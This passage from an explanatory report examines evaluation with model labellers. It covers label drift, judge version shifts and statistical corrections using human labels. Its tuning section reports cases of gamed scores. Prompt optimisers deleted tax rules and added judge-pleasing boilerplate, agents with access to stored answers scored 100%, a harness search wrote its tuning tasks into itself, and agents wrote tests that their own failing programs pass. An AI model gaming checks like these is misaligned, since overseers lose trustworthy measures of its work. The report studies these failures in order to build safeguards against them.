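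These correlations cover all entries, from poor to excellent, and large quality differences are hard to reverse. *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) found that agreement with human labels was worse at the top of the ranking, where buyers usually choose. Some entries fell by up to 50 places, and many differences were significant only under the model's labels. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) adds that such labels tend to favour search systems that themselves use language models. Newer labellers probably make fewer mistakes, but the problem at the top follows from the reversal condition, because a smaller true gap takes fewer extra shared errors to reverse.

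The firm can therefore use model labels to discard routers that are far behind. It shouldn't use them alone to choose between two routers a few points apart, particularly if one is related to the labeller.

### When the labeller changes

Suppose the firm replaces its labeller with a newer model that errs on 5% of invoices instead of 10%. Candidate A's errors are still independent of the labeller's, so the shared errors fall to 0.25% of invoices. A's agreement score rises from 86% to 90.5%, although A has not changed. This is label drift, a change in scores caused by changing the labeller rather than the systems tested. If the firm tested A before and after the switch, it might credit its engineers with the 4.5-point gain.

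B's new score depends on which mistakes the new labeller makes:

| System | Old labels | New labels, B still shares 80% of the labeller's errors | New labels, B's errors independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 86% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Candidate B | 94% | 91% | 84.2% |
| A perfect system | 90% | 95% | 95% |

In the middle column, B still leads even though the labeller makes half as many mistakes. A more accurate labeller raises the score that a fully correct system would get, but it doesn't guarantee that the systems are ranked correctly.

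A newer labeller is not always better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax as judges of fixed answers. Accuracy improved reliably only between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next size up. None of the nine comparisons between adjacent MiniMax releases showed a reliable gain.

The direction of a change is just as hard to predict. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. Two of the new versions were more lenient than the old ones, and the third seemed stricter on a specially constructed sample but not clearly so on a broader one. Between 37% and 59% of the choices for the top 30% changed. Some of that was ordinary variation between runs, but the version change accounted for 12 to 35 percentage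 points. One new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score but wrote a different justification for each.

Zhang and Yang then found that GPT-5.5 graded more strictly than GPT-5.4, by 0.73 standard deviations on the broader set. With a fixed pass mark, switching models would have changed the result for a third of the proposals. The models were grading proposals, not writing reference answers, so the size of these effects doesn't carry over to invoice labels. But a firm that reruns its labelling prompt on a new model also risks a shift in its labels.

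When a vendor retires the labelling model, the firm can still use the old labels, but it can't label next month's invoices in the same way or check how the model would answer a corrected prompt. Juni and colleagues trained a substitute because the model that originally labelled the spine scans was unavailable.

A labeller can also become outdated while it is still on sale, because the systems being tested improve. Suppose the original labeller errs on 10% of invoices. A router errs on 8% and gives the same wrong answer as the labeller on 5%, so it scores 92%. After an upgrade, the router errs on only 3% and shares the labeller's wrong answer on 1%. Its score falls to 89% because it now disagrees with the labeller more often, and the firm would probably cancel the upgrade.

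To find out whether a candidate is more accurate than the labeller, an accountant only needs to check the invoices on which they disagree. Each invoice has two possible answers, so either the candidate or the labeller is right on each of these, and whichever is right more often is more accurate overall. A disagrees with the original labeller on 280 invoices and is right on 190 of them, so it is more accurate than the labeller. B disagrees on 120 and is right on 40, so it is less accurate.

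### When the labelling instructions decide the score

The instructions given to a labeller can affect the labels as much as the choice of labeller. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, studied labels for hallucinations, which are false or invented statements in a model's answer. Three small models each answered 300 questions, and a person labelled all 900 answers. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed well with the first (kappa 0.81).

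Seven models then labelled the same answers under two criteria. The support criterion counts any statement that the short reference answer doesn't back up. The factual criterion counts only statements that contradict the reference or are specific and false. An answer that names the right person and adds a correct birth date fails the support criterion if the reference gives only the name.

On Mistral's answers, GPT-5.4's kappa with the human labels was 0.02 under the support criterion and 0.62 under the factual one. Further tests with GPT-5 mini showed that the criterion caused this difference, not the length or structure of the prompt. The next table shows the share of each model's answers labelled "hallucination", calculated from the human rates and the published biases.

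| Labels from | Gemma | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 38% | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4, support | 79% | 81% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4, factual | 38% | 47% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, support | 45% | 48% | 54% |
| Llama-3-8B, factual | 22% | 21% | 13% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 evidently applied the same instructions differently in the support rows. Switching from one to the other would change Mistral's measured hallucination rate by 45 points.

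With Llama-3-8B as the labeller, the ranking reversed, and Mistral went from worst to best. But Llama-3-8B is too small to be a realistic choice of strong labeller, and the four commercial models ranked the systems in the same order as humans did under every prompt tested. This supports using strong labellers for ranking, although the test covered only three systems. The gaps between systems were less reliable than their order. Under GPT-5.4's support labels, Gemma's lead over Llama shrank from about 7 points to 2, while Llama's lead over Mistral grew from 6 points to 18.

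The invoice firm faces a similar choice. The rule "Query any invoice that the purchase order doesn't fully support" would stop an invoice with an ordinary delivery charge that the order didn't mention, while "Query any invoice that contradicts the purchase order" would let it through. The accounts department has to choose a rule before a model applies it 2,000 times.

### Keeping scores comparable

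The firm should give each set of labels a version number and record the exact model, the date, the full prompt, the harness, and the payment policy in force, since a new approval threshold changes the right answers. It should also store the labels themselves, because a rerun with the same setup may not reproduce them. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) measured how often an identically configured judge changes its verdicts from one run to the next.

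The firm should also keep the old labels after making new ones, and save every system's answers. It can then rescore all the systems together against the new labels with a short program and no new model runs. Publishing scores under both the old and new labels for one round shows how much of each change came from the labels. If the firm no longer has an old system's answers and can't run it again, that system should stay in the old table.

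A single correction can't convert old scores into new ones. In the invoice example, the better labeller raises A's score by 4.5 points and lowers B's. Zhang and Yang tried to map old scores onto new ones for two of their model pairs. Even a line fitted to the whole broader set explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed.

They suggest testing a new judge with about 200 calls on a fixed sample before relying on it. If it gives nearly everything the same score, the evaluator shouldn't use it. If it ranks the items in a different order, everything needs rescoring. If only the general level of the scores has moved, a correction may be enough. The firm's labeller would fail the first check if it answered "pay" to almost every invoice.

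Vendors sometimes update a model without notice and keep the same name. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes having the current judge rescore a fixed set of human-labeled items at regular intervals. Because the items and labels don't change, a lasting shift in the results must come from the judge. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method correctly identified the judge as the source of the shift in all 60 runs. After a change to a stricter prompt, it did so in 110 of 120. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new result, a common alternative, raised false alarms in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

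The accuracy of such a check depends on its sample. In Zhang and Yang's tests, the fixed sample overstated the change in one open model and understated the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, measuring it as 0.45 standard deviations instead of 0.73. The firm should draw its fixed set of invoices at random from ordinary work rather than fill it with obvious frauds and perfect paperwork.

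## What happens when a harness is tuned against flawed labels or judges

One wrong label makes a system lose a point on one invoice. Tuning against that label can build a lasting fault into the harness, because the tuning loop treats every lost point as a defect in the harness and looks for an edit that recovers it. If the labeller made the same mistake on many invoices, a single edit can recover all of those points, and the router then makes that mistake on every invoice of the same kind.

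Suppose the invoice firm's largest model overlooks the rule that procurement must review anything over $25,000. It labels 80 such invoices "pay" when the right answer is "query", which is 4% of the 2,000, and gets the rest right. The firm's router follows the rule and queries all 80, but it misroutes another 6% of invoices. An optimiser finds 120 disagreements between the router and the labels on the 1,200 tuning invoices. In 48 of them, the router queried a large invoice from an approved supplier that was labelled "pay". The other 72 have little in common. The edit that would most increase agreement with the labels is therefore a rule against querying an approved supplier's invoice because of its size.

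| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the 1,200 tuning invoices | 90% | 94% |
| Agreement on the 400 held-out invoices | 90% | 94% |
| True accuracy on both sets | 94% | 90% |

The full gain appears on the held-out invoices because the same model labelled them and made the same mistake. Changing the protocol, for example with new file names or a new page layout, wouldn't expose the problem either, because the labels would stay the same.

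The feedback also gets worse as the router improves. At the start, wrong labels cause 48 of the 120 disagreements, or 40%. If the engineers fix half of the router's real errors, wrong labels cause 48 of the remaining 84, or 57%. An optimiser working on a nearly perfect router would learn almost entirely from the labeller's mistakes.

Scattered mistakes do much less harm. If the 80 mislabelled invoices had nothing in common, no general rule could reproduce the errors. The optimiser could fit the errors only by memorising particular invoices, and testing on the held-out set would reveal that.

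### Over-optimising a proxy

Researchers first measured this effect carefully when training language models. The reward model that scores answers during training is a proxy for the human judgement that developers care about, and too much optimisation against it exploits its errors.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how much optimisation against a reward model is too much. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller proxy reward models on most of its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. When they optimised a language model against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

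One of their methods was to generate many answers and keep the one the proxy scored highest. The gold score then followed the formula

gold score = *d* × (α − β*d*)

where *d* measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants for each proxy. The gold score peaks at *d* = α / 2β. At twice that distance, the answers are no better than they were without any optimisation. Larger proxies and more training labels led to better gold scores.

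Random noise alone doesn't produce such a fall. If the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, then on average

true gain = proxy gain × variance of true score ÷ (variance of true score + variance of noise)

With equal variances, half of the gain in the proxy's score is real, so the true score rises more slowly than the proxy's but never falls. Gao and colleagues concluded that their proxies must have had another kind of error, or noise with a different distribution. Similarly, scattered mistakes on invoices shrink the gain from tuning, while systematic mistakes can turn it into a loss.

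The gold standard in these experiments was a model, so they don't show directly what people would have thought of the answers. They also changed or filtered a model's answers and left the harness alone. A harness search tries far fewer candidates, dozens compared with as many as 60,000 answers in some of these experiments, but the harness optimiser reads the failed cases and can tailor an edit to a labeller's mistake.

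### Cases from contract and code review

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives the fullest account of this problem in working systems. Over several months, Wahi tuned harnesses with loops in which one model rewrote another's prompt and kept the version with the better score. The ten test suites have 9 to 100 cases each. Nine cover contracts and compliance, and the tenth covers software quality.

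For the compliance suites, the labels came from human contract reviewers, who decided whether each clause broke a rule, marked the offending text and wrote down their reasons. Programs checked a system's decision and the text it marked, and a model judge compared the system's reasons with the reviewer's. In two larger contract suites, a model judge decided whether the output satisfied a written statement of what it should contain. For the software suite, senior engineers scored 15 of the 54 code directories. A model scored the other 39, after tuning had brought its scores to within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average.

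The most damaging case began with a fault in the software that turned reviewers' decisions into labels. The software labelled a clause compliant whenever the record lacked a particular piece of text, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement that lacked compulsory tax clauses therefore counted as compliant. The system lost a point for correctly reporting the missing clauses, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score but made the system worse at checking compliance.

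In another case, the judge of written reasons favoured certain words, and the optimiser added an instruction to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The pass rate for reasons rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no better at identifying violations. Wahi describes the whole gain as camouflage, though some of it may have been deserved, because the same judge had also failed a sound explanation for lacking an expected phrase. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because if both rates come from one compliance suite, they cover different numbers of cases. In a suite of at most 19 cases, 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13, and 80.0% must be 4 out of 5, 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15.

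A third optimiser, meant to improve a model that scored code from 1 to 5, replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The model then wrote prose that the evaluation software couldn't read, so the software filled in a 3 for every score. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, so the loop chose the broken prompt, and only a human audit caught it. The original prompt had therefore done worse than a constant guess of 3. Comparing every candidate with a constant answer would have revealed this before any tuning. The firm can likewise compare its routers with a program that always answers "pay".

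The software suite also provides an example of tuning on too few examples. A scoring prompt exactly matched the labels on 12 of the 15 directories used to calibrate it (80%), but on only 28 of all 54 (51.9%). If those 12 still matched, only 16 of the other 39 did (41%). Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, but people labelled the first 15 directories and a model labelled the other 39, so part of the drop could be label drift.

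On a suite of 47 contract cases, agents with access to stored answers scored 100%, where a clean run gave 68.1%.

### Which part failed?

These failures have different causes, and a better judge would have prevented only some of them.

| Failure | Source of the error | A check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted tax rules | Software that processed human decisions | Compare each label with the reviewer's comment |
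| Favoured wording | The model judge | Score the detection of violations separately |
| Broken prompt wins | Software that read the scores | Count unreadable output as a failure |
| 80% becomes 51.9% | Few calibration cases, perhaps also the change of labeller | Report human-labelled and model-labelled directories separately |
| Perfect scores | Access to stored answers | Rerun without that access |

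The deleted tax rules are the closest match to the invoice firm's situation, although people made the original decisions in the tax case. An optimiser only measures whether the output matches the label, so it would have deleted the same rules if a strong model had misread the tax law.

The judges also made mistakes. One contract clause contained both an illegal 36-month initial term and a stray semicolon. The system correctly reported the term, but the judge failed the system for not reporting the semicolon. In the software suite, a judge rated a service 4 out of 5 for robustness, while the human expert rated it 1 because it would eventually run out of memory and crash.

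A judge that marked everything exactly one point too high would do no harm, because it would still rank the candidates correctly, as Wahi (2026) points out in a follow-up paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. The paper distinguishes two outcomes of tuning against a faulty score. The score can rise while real performance stays the same, as with the favoured wording, or while real performance falls, as with the tax rules. Wahi acknowledges that these cases are not a controlled estimate of how performance changes as tuning continues.

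Rewriting the judge's instructions did little to improve it. With the original scoring guide, the judge matched the labels on 25 of the 54 directories. Four rewrites, with stricter definitions or caps for known defects, matched on 23 to 25. Asking for the reasons before the score, without changing the guide, raised the number to 28. Wahi takes this as evidence that restricting the form of a judge's output works better than giving it advice. The evidence is thin, since the final version beat the original by three directories in one run each, and a model produced most of the labels.

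The study has one author, most of its suites have fewer than 20 cases, and each pass rate comes from a single run. All the models belong to one unnamed family, and the systems aren't public, so nobody else can repeat the tests. The results are good evidence that a tuning loop can do these things, but they can't show how often it does.

### Controlled tests

In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tuned prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic. In some runs, they replaced the correct answers in the tuning data with wrong or random ones. Surprisingly, this did not significantly lower accuracy on the test questions compared with tuning on correct answers.

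The paper's explanation is that prompt tuning mostly adds general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short, and rarely takes anything from a particular question. That advice helps even if the answers used to produce it are wrong. Accuracy on the arithmetic test fell when the questions used to choose between prompts also had wrong answers, but each setup had only five runs and the drop was barely statistically significant.

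This is reassuring about scattered errors, but it may not apply to the invoice case, because the wrong answers were mostly random. For arithmetic, for example, they came from adding a random whole number to the correct result. No sensible instruction could reproduce those errors, but one sentence in a prompt can reproduce a labeller's misunderstanding of the payment policy.

Evidence from training suggests that flawed tests do moderate harm. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), agents trained on a set that included tasks with flawed tests still improved by 0.4 to 2.3 points over three runs, while agents trained on the cleaned set improved by 2.8 to 5.1 points. The flawed tests cut the average gain by more than half. Training changes a model's weights, so the effect may differ in size when a harness is tuned instead.

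Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, tested a more extreme arrangement in which agents wrote programs to play Atari games, wrote the tests for those programs, and could change both over ten rounds. On Breakout, GPT-5.5's final program passed all the tests GPT-5.5 had written but scored 7.4 points, compared with 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for a human. On Seaquest, its final program again passed all the tests but scored zero.

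They then added a hidden audit that played the game with the old and new programs and rejected edits that clearly lowered the score. The agent saw only whether each edit had passed. GPT-5.5's average on Breakout rose to 15.2, and all six models tested did better with the audit than without it. When the agent could see the audit's scores, GPT-5.5 averaged only 8.3. Each average comes from three runs, some of which differed widely, but an improvement across all six models is unlikely to be luck.

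The audit works because a game's score is correct by definition. If the invoice firm hid 400 invoices from its optimiser but used the same model to label them as it used for the tuning data, the faulty rule about large invoices would pass the audit. The audit labels have to be independent of the tuning labels as well as hidden from the optimiser.

A model judge can also decide whether to accept each edit without any labels at all. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, assume that such a judge works out its own answer and approves whatever matches it. Its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is then

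discrimination = ½ × (1 + *c* − ρ)

where *c* is the share of right answers it approves and ρ is the share of wrong answers it approves. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the invoice example, the labeller approves 1,080 of the router's 1,128 right answers before the edit and none of its 72 wrong ones, so its discrimination is 0.98. After the edit, it approves all 1,080 right answers but also 48 of the 120 wrong ones, and its discrimination falls to 0.80. The labeller hasn't changed, but tuning has filled the router's output with the kind of mistake it can't see.

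Chen and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether a judge can solve the tasks before letting it control a loop. In their trials, which used tasks with a single correct answer, judges that failed this check accepted harmful edits. One judge that passed accepted no harmful edits but rejected too many good ones. They consider passing the check necessary but not sufficient.

Some apparent damage from tuning is a measurement fault. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) used three optimisers to improve the accuracy of answers to prompts that also asked for citations, which weren't scored. On one set of questions, citation failures rose by 11 to 42 percentage points. But 98% of the new failures were replies in which the software found no answer to check, because the model had spent its 200-token limit on reasoning. With a limit of 1,024 tokens,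 the increase in citation failures disappeared and accuracy rose further. The reference answers were correct, so the study didn't test tuning against wrong labels. It shows that tuning on an incomplete score doesn't always harm the requirements the score leaves out, and that evaluators should check for cut-off replies before blaming the optimiser.

Even a prompt change that looks like a deliberate trick can be harmless. In *PrefPO*, Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026) used a model to check prompts for attempts to game the grading criteria. It flagged 86% of the prompts tuned by one optimiser and 37% of those tuned by another, but also 13% of the original prompts. In one example, the optimiser changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". A reply of 65 sentences still does what the user asked, although the new wording is needlessly strict.

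The most direct test of what the invoice firm is doing would be to tune one harness on a strong model's labels and another on expert labels, then score both against expert labels. None of these experiments ran this test.

### Safeguards, and the errors they let through

Wahi responded to the failures with a system called PROCTOR, which divides the work among four roles. The Critic explains why cases failed, the Optimizer drafts an edit, and the Teacher grades the draft. All three are models without tools, and none can apply a change. Only the Orchestrator can run tests and edit the prompt. An edit goes through these steps:

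1. A program rejects the edit if it adds more than one example, normally if it changes more than two instructions, or if it tells the system to read files or run commands. The edited prompt must also still produce output in the agreed format.
2. The Teacher reads the edit and judges whether it is general, clear and workable. It can reject an edit that the program accepted, but it can't rescue one that the program rejected.
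3. The Orchestrator applies the edit, reruns the tuning cases and undoes the edit if the pass rate falls.
4. It also runs a frozen holdout and records only the total score.

The tests run in isolation, without access to stored results. The 2026 paper *Harmony Harness* gives a reason to hide the grader as well. In its experiments, a harness search that could read the grader's raw error messages wrote its tuning tasks into the harness. The paper also notes that the Meta-Harness code itself does not stop a harness from editing the files used to score it.

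The last safeguard is to include a few cases whose official answers a system couldn't reach by honest analysis. One such case, created by accident, required the system to report a full stop in a standard introduction as a fatal violation. A system that passes it has probably seen the answers. This is harder with invoices, because a router that checks poorly can match a wrong "pay" label by chance. The firm would need several such invoices, and it should keep them out of the tuning set so that the optimiser doesn't learn from them.

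In about 50 rounds of tuning, these safeguards stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six were edits that the Teacher had approved but that lowered the score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. This supports not giving the Teacher the final say. Two others are weaker evidence for the safeguards, because the Optimizer's instructions allowed three examples per edit while the program allowed only one.

The best evidence that PROCTOR's improvements carry over to new cases comes from a contract suite of 100 cases. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 tuning cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out ones. Wahi considers the match unlikely to be a coincidence, but the held-out gain is a net change of only two cases. A net change of one case would have been 5.3 points, and three would have been 15.8. A model judge scored both sets, so the gain could carry over even if the system had partly learnt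 to produce answers that the judge scores highly.

PROCTOR's safeguards are much better at catching broken prompts and leaked answers than at catching wrong labels. An edit that deletes a tax rule can be short and leave the output format intact. It raises the score on the tuning cases, and on the holdout too if the same faulty software produced the holdout labels. The Teacher might flag the edit, but it grades edits against the failures they are meant to fix, and a correct answer counts as one of those failures when its label is wrong.

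A second judge can sometimes reveal the problem. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger judge from another model family also scores the training judge's set of answers at regular intervals. If the judges differ only in leniency, the gap between their scores stays constant. A growing gap suggests that the system is learning to score well with the training judge in particular. The invoice firm could have another vendor's model label the held-out invoices. If that model labels them all correctly, agreement with its labels would fall from 94% to 90% after the faulty edit. But leading models often share mistakes, and if this one misses the same rule, the firm would see nothing wrong.

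Tuning a harness instead of a model's weights also lets the firm read the edits. Wahi suggests asking whether a new rule would still be correct if every test case were different. A $25,000 limit passes this test if it comes from the payment policy, but not if it was inferred from a few failed cases. The rule against querying large invoices contradicts the policy outright, so an accountant could reject it after reading one sentence.

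## How many human labels are needed, and how to combine them with model labels

At five minutes per invoice, an accountant could label 200 of the firm's 2,000 invoices in a little over two working days. The firm already has the largest model's label for every invoice and can use the accountant's labels to correct the agreement scores. How much human work this saves depends on how accurate the model's labels are, and on whether the firm wants to know one router's accuracy or which of two routers is better.

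### Correcting an agreement score

Suppose the accountant labels a random sample of invoices without seeing the model's labels. For each invoice, the firm notes whether the router was correct according to the accountant (1 or 0) and whether it agreed with the model (1 or 0). The average difference between the two shows how far off the agreement score is:

corrected accuracy = agreement score on all items + average of (correct − agrees) on the sample

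Candidate B from the earlier example is 88% accurate but agrees with the labeller on 94% of the invoices. On average, a random sample of 200 would break down like this:

| | B agrees with the model | B disagrees with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant finds B correct | 172 | 4 |
| Accountant finds B wrong | 16 | 8 |

The 16 invoices on which B and the model are both wrong count −1 each, and the 4 on which only the model is wrong count +1 each. The average difference is −12/200, or −6 points, which lowers the score from 94% to 88%.

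This is a simple case of the general method introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023). The method combines many predictions with a few trusted measurements, and its confidence intervals remain valid however poor the predictions are. Survey statisticians have long used similar corrections. The trusted items must be representative of the rest, and the predictions must come from a model that hasn't learnt from those items. If the firm had refined the labeller's prompt on the same 200 invoices, the correction would probably be too small.

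The standard error has two parts:

standard error = √( variance of (correct − agrees) / *n* + variance of agreement / *N* )

Here *n* is the number of items with human labels and *N* the number with only model labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues average the agreement over those *N* items alone, which hardly changes the estimate. With *n* = 200 and *N* = 1,800, the standard error for B is about 2.3 points, roughly what the 200 human labels would give alone. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the first part, so having the model label another 10,000 invoices would barely reduce it.

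The correction does make the confidence interval reliable. B's uncorrected interval, 93% to 95%, misses the true accuracy, while the corrected one, about 84% to 92%, contains it. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) found the same problem in comparisons of translation systems. Intervals based only on a language model's scores were supposed to contain the true difference between two systems 95% of the time, but did so about 30% of the time. With the correction, they did so close to 95% of the time.

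A weighted average of the corrected estimate and the human-only estimate can be more precise than either. For B, the best weighting is about half and half, which lowers the standard error to 2.1 points. The firm would need 239 human labels to get the same precision without the model, so the model's labels add as much precision as 39 more human labels would. The next table adds candidate A, which is 95% accurate and makes its errors independently of the labeller.

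| Router | Human labels alone | Full correction | Best weighting | What the 200 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 points | 2.3 points | 1.4 points | 259 labels |
| B | 2.3 points | 2.3 points | 2.1 points | 239 labels |

For A, the full correction is much worse than ignoring the labelling model's answers. A rarely makes mistakes, but the labelling model makes twice as many, and the correction relies on an estimate of that model's error rate from only 200 invoices.

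Even a small saving may be worthwhile, since the firm has already paid for the model's labels. A firm that still had to buy them might not break even. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), a trusted label cost about 16 times as much as a model judge's score. At that ratio, 2,000 model labels would cost as much as 125 human ones.

To measure B's accuracy to within 3 points, the firm would need about 450 human labels, or 385 with the best weighting. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for planning sample sizes. Very small samples are of little use. With 15 human-scored items, as in Wahi's software suite, and a pass rate near 50%, an estimate from human labels alone has a standard error of 13 points.

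### Why the saving is at most half

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the labelling model is no more accurate than the system it scores, no correction can make the human labels worth more than twice their number. This limit helps explain the modest savings in the invoice example, where the firm's 200 human labels could be worth at most 400, even with unlimited model labels. The firm would still need at least half as many human labels as it would without the model.

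Suppose, as a favourable case, that a router and the labeller each err on 5% of invoices, but never on the same ones. They disagree on 10% of invoices, and the firm can measure that share precisely without human labels. It needs human labels to find out that half of the disagreements are the labeller's errors. Knowing the disagreement rate removes almost half of the variance in the estimate of the router's error rate, so 200 human labels can give an estimate as precise as up to 380 would on their own.

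Errors that the router and the labeller share reduce the benefit of adding model labels, because they count as successes in the agreement score. In the extreme case, the router is right whenever the labeller is right, and on some other items too, so the labeller shares all of the router's errors. Then 200 human labels combined with model labels are worth at most 225 human labels alone.

The theorem assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, that the human-labelled items are a random sample, and that the correction gives the right result on average without using knowledge about which items are hard. It also assumes that the labeller is right at least half the time and no more often than the system. (With more than two possible answers, the labeller's accuracy means how often it correctly judges whether the system's answer is right.) Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to labellers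 that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, but only when the correction is prediction-powered inference.

Candidate A meets the accuracy condition because it is right on 95% of invoices and the labeller on 90%. B narrowly misses it at 88%. Under a more general version of the theorem, which covers B, human labels can be worth at most 2/ε times their number if the labeller's error rate is a fraction ε of the system's. For B, ε is 10/12 and the limit is 2.4, but the labels are worth only about 1.2 times their number.

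Measured savings were also mostly below the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, adding model labels more than doubled the value of the human labels only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Those models are old, but the theorem depends only on how the labeller compares with the system, so the same limit applies to newer labellers when they score equally new systems.

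The saving can be large when the labeller is far better than the system. If the firm's labeller erred on only 1% of invoices, independently of B, combining its labels with the 200 human labels would give an estimate about as precise as 1,100 human labels alone. Model labels are therefore much more useful for testing a cheap router than for testing the newest model. The saving can also exceed the limit on tasks that are easier to check than to do.

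Correcting the model labels separately for each group of items could also help, because the labelling model may be much better than the system being tested on some topics. Such an advantage was rare when Dorner and colleagues had a Claude model judge the weaker GPT-4 on 57 MMLU subjects. Claude's judgments more than doubled the effective number of ground-truth labels in only six of them.

Later papers have mostly compared methods of correction, and none overturns the limit. The main alternative to prediction-powered inference estimates how often the labeller recognises a right answer and how often it recognises a wrong one, then uses those rates to work back from the agreement score to the true accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adapts this method for language models. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* builds the same kind of error rates into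 its estimate.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples the full correction is always more precise than the rival method, and that for yes-or-no outcomes no method is more precise than the best weighting. The labeller detects only a third of B's errors, so the rival method would give B's estimate a standard error of about 5.2 points, more than twice that of the human labels alone.

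### Comparing two routers takes fewer labels

The firm may not need to know B's accuracy if it only wants to choose between A and B. When both routers give an invoice the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so that invoice can't affect the difference between them. In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) builds a testing method on this fact.

If A's errors are unrelated to those of B and the labeller, A and B disagree on about 316 of the 2,000 invoices. The accountant labels those and finds A right on 228 and B right on 88. A therefore leads by 140 invoices, or 7 percentage points, and labelling the other 1,684 couldn't change that.

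Sometimes the firm needs no labels. If a vendor's update changes a router's answer on 10 of the 2,000 invoices, its accuracy on them can't have moved by more than half a point. Balachandran tested the method on 785 pairs of old and new models and could approve 56% of harmless updates without any labels. When labels were needed, the method typically used 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling items at random.

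This also reduces the human work needed to detect a gain from harness tuning. The earlier formula gives the number of invoices to run, and only those on which the two versions differ need a human label:

human labels = 8 × (share that differ)² ÷ gain²

| Gain to detect | Human labels if 10% differ | Human labels if 20% differ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 32 | 128 |
| 3 points | 89 | 356 |
| 2 points | 200 | 800 |

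The method works only if the same answer always gets the same mark. That is true of "pay" and "query", but not of emails that a person or model grades for quality. The method also doesn't measure how good either router is, since both could be wrong on many of the invoices nobody checked.

Adding model labels would reduce the number of human labels needed to compare A and B by less than a further 1%. Gao and colleagues show that the reduction is roughly the square of the correlation between the human and model score differences, and for A and B that correlation is about 0.06. The labeller shares so many errors with B that it is right on only 51% of the invoices where A and B differ, which is barely better than chance.

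Scoring both systems on the same items was more precise in at least 92% of the comparisons on each dataset in the study. With few human labels, the standard significance test can too often report differences that don't exist. A permutation test was more reliable. It repeatedly flips the direction of individual differences at random to see what chance alone could produce.

### Random items for the estimate, disagreements for finding errors

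A firm with little time might ask its accountant to review only the invoices on which a router and the labeller disagree. For B, that means 120 invoices, and the labeller was wrong on 40 of them. Correcting those labels raises B's agreement score from 94% to 96%, but its true accuracy is still 88%.

The review made the score less accurate because it could only find labelling errors that had counted against B. The labeller made another 160 errors that B also made, and the firm reviewed none of those invoices. If the firm reviewed A's results the same way, A would score 95.5%, which is still lower than B's score.

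A random sample of 200 invoices would contain about 16 of those shared errors. The firm should therefore use a random sample to estimate accuracy and a separate sample of disagreements to look for wrong labels and unclear rules. It shouldn't simply pool the two, because disagreements would then be heavily overrepresented.

Labels from invoices on which B agrees with the model and those on which it disagrees can be combined by weighting each label to reflect its invoice's chance of selection, but most of the labels should still go to the agreements. With 200 labels, the best split for B puts only about 20 among the disagreements, for a standard error of about 2.1 points. Labelling all 120 disagreements would leave 80 labels for the other 1,880 invoices and raise the standard error to 2.9 points. That is worse than a plain random sample, because most of B's errors are among the agreements.

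Using more systems makes the search for wrong labels more effective. The accountant would find about 192 of the labeller's 200 errors by reviewing the roughly 358 invoices on which A, B and the labeller don't all agree. The search finds so many because A's errors are unrelated to B's and the labeller's. Leading models often share mistakes, so a real search would probably miss more.

Simple statistics are enough for the search. Land and Bikel ranked items by how often the ten most capable models rejected the official answer, and GPT-5.4 judged 91.5% of the 200 most suspicious items to be mislabelled, nearly as many as with their full method. Before fitting the full method, they had to set aside 1,685 items (8%) on which every generative model gave the same answer. Most of those answers matched the official one, and where they all contradicted it, the official answer was suspect. But if a model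 also wrote the official answers, as at the invoice firm, a mistake that every model makes produces no disagreement, and only a random human check can find it.

### Using labels from earlier rounds

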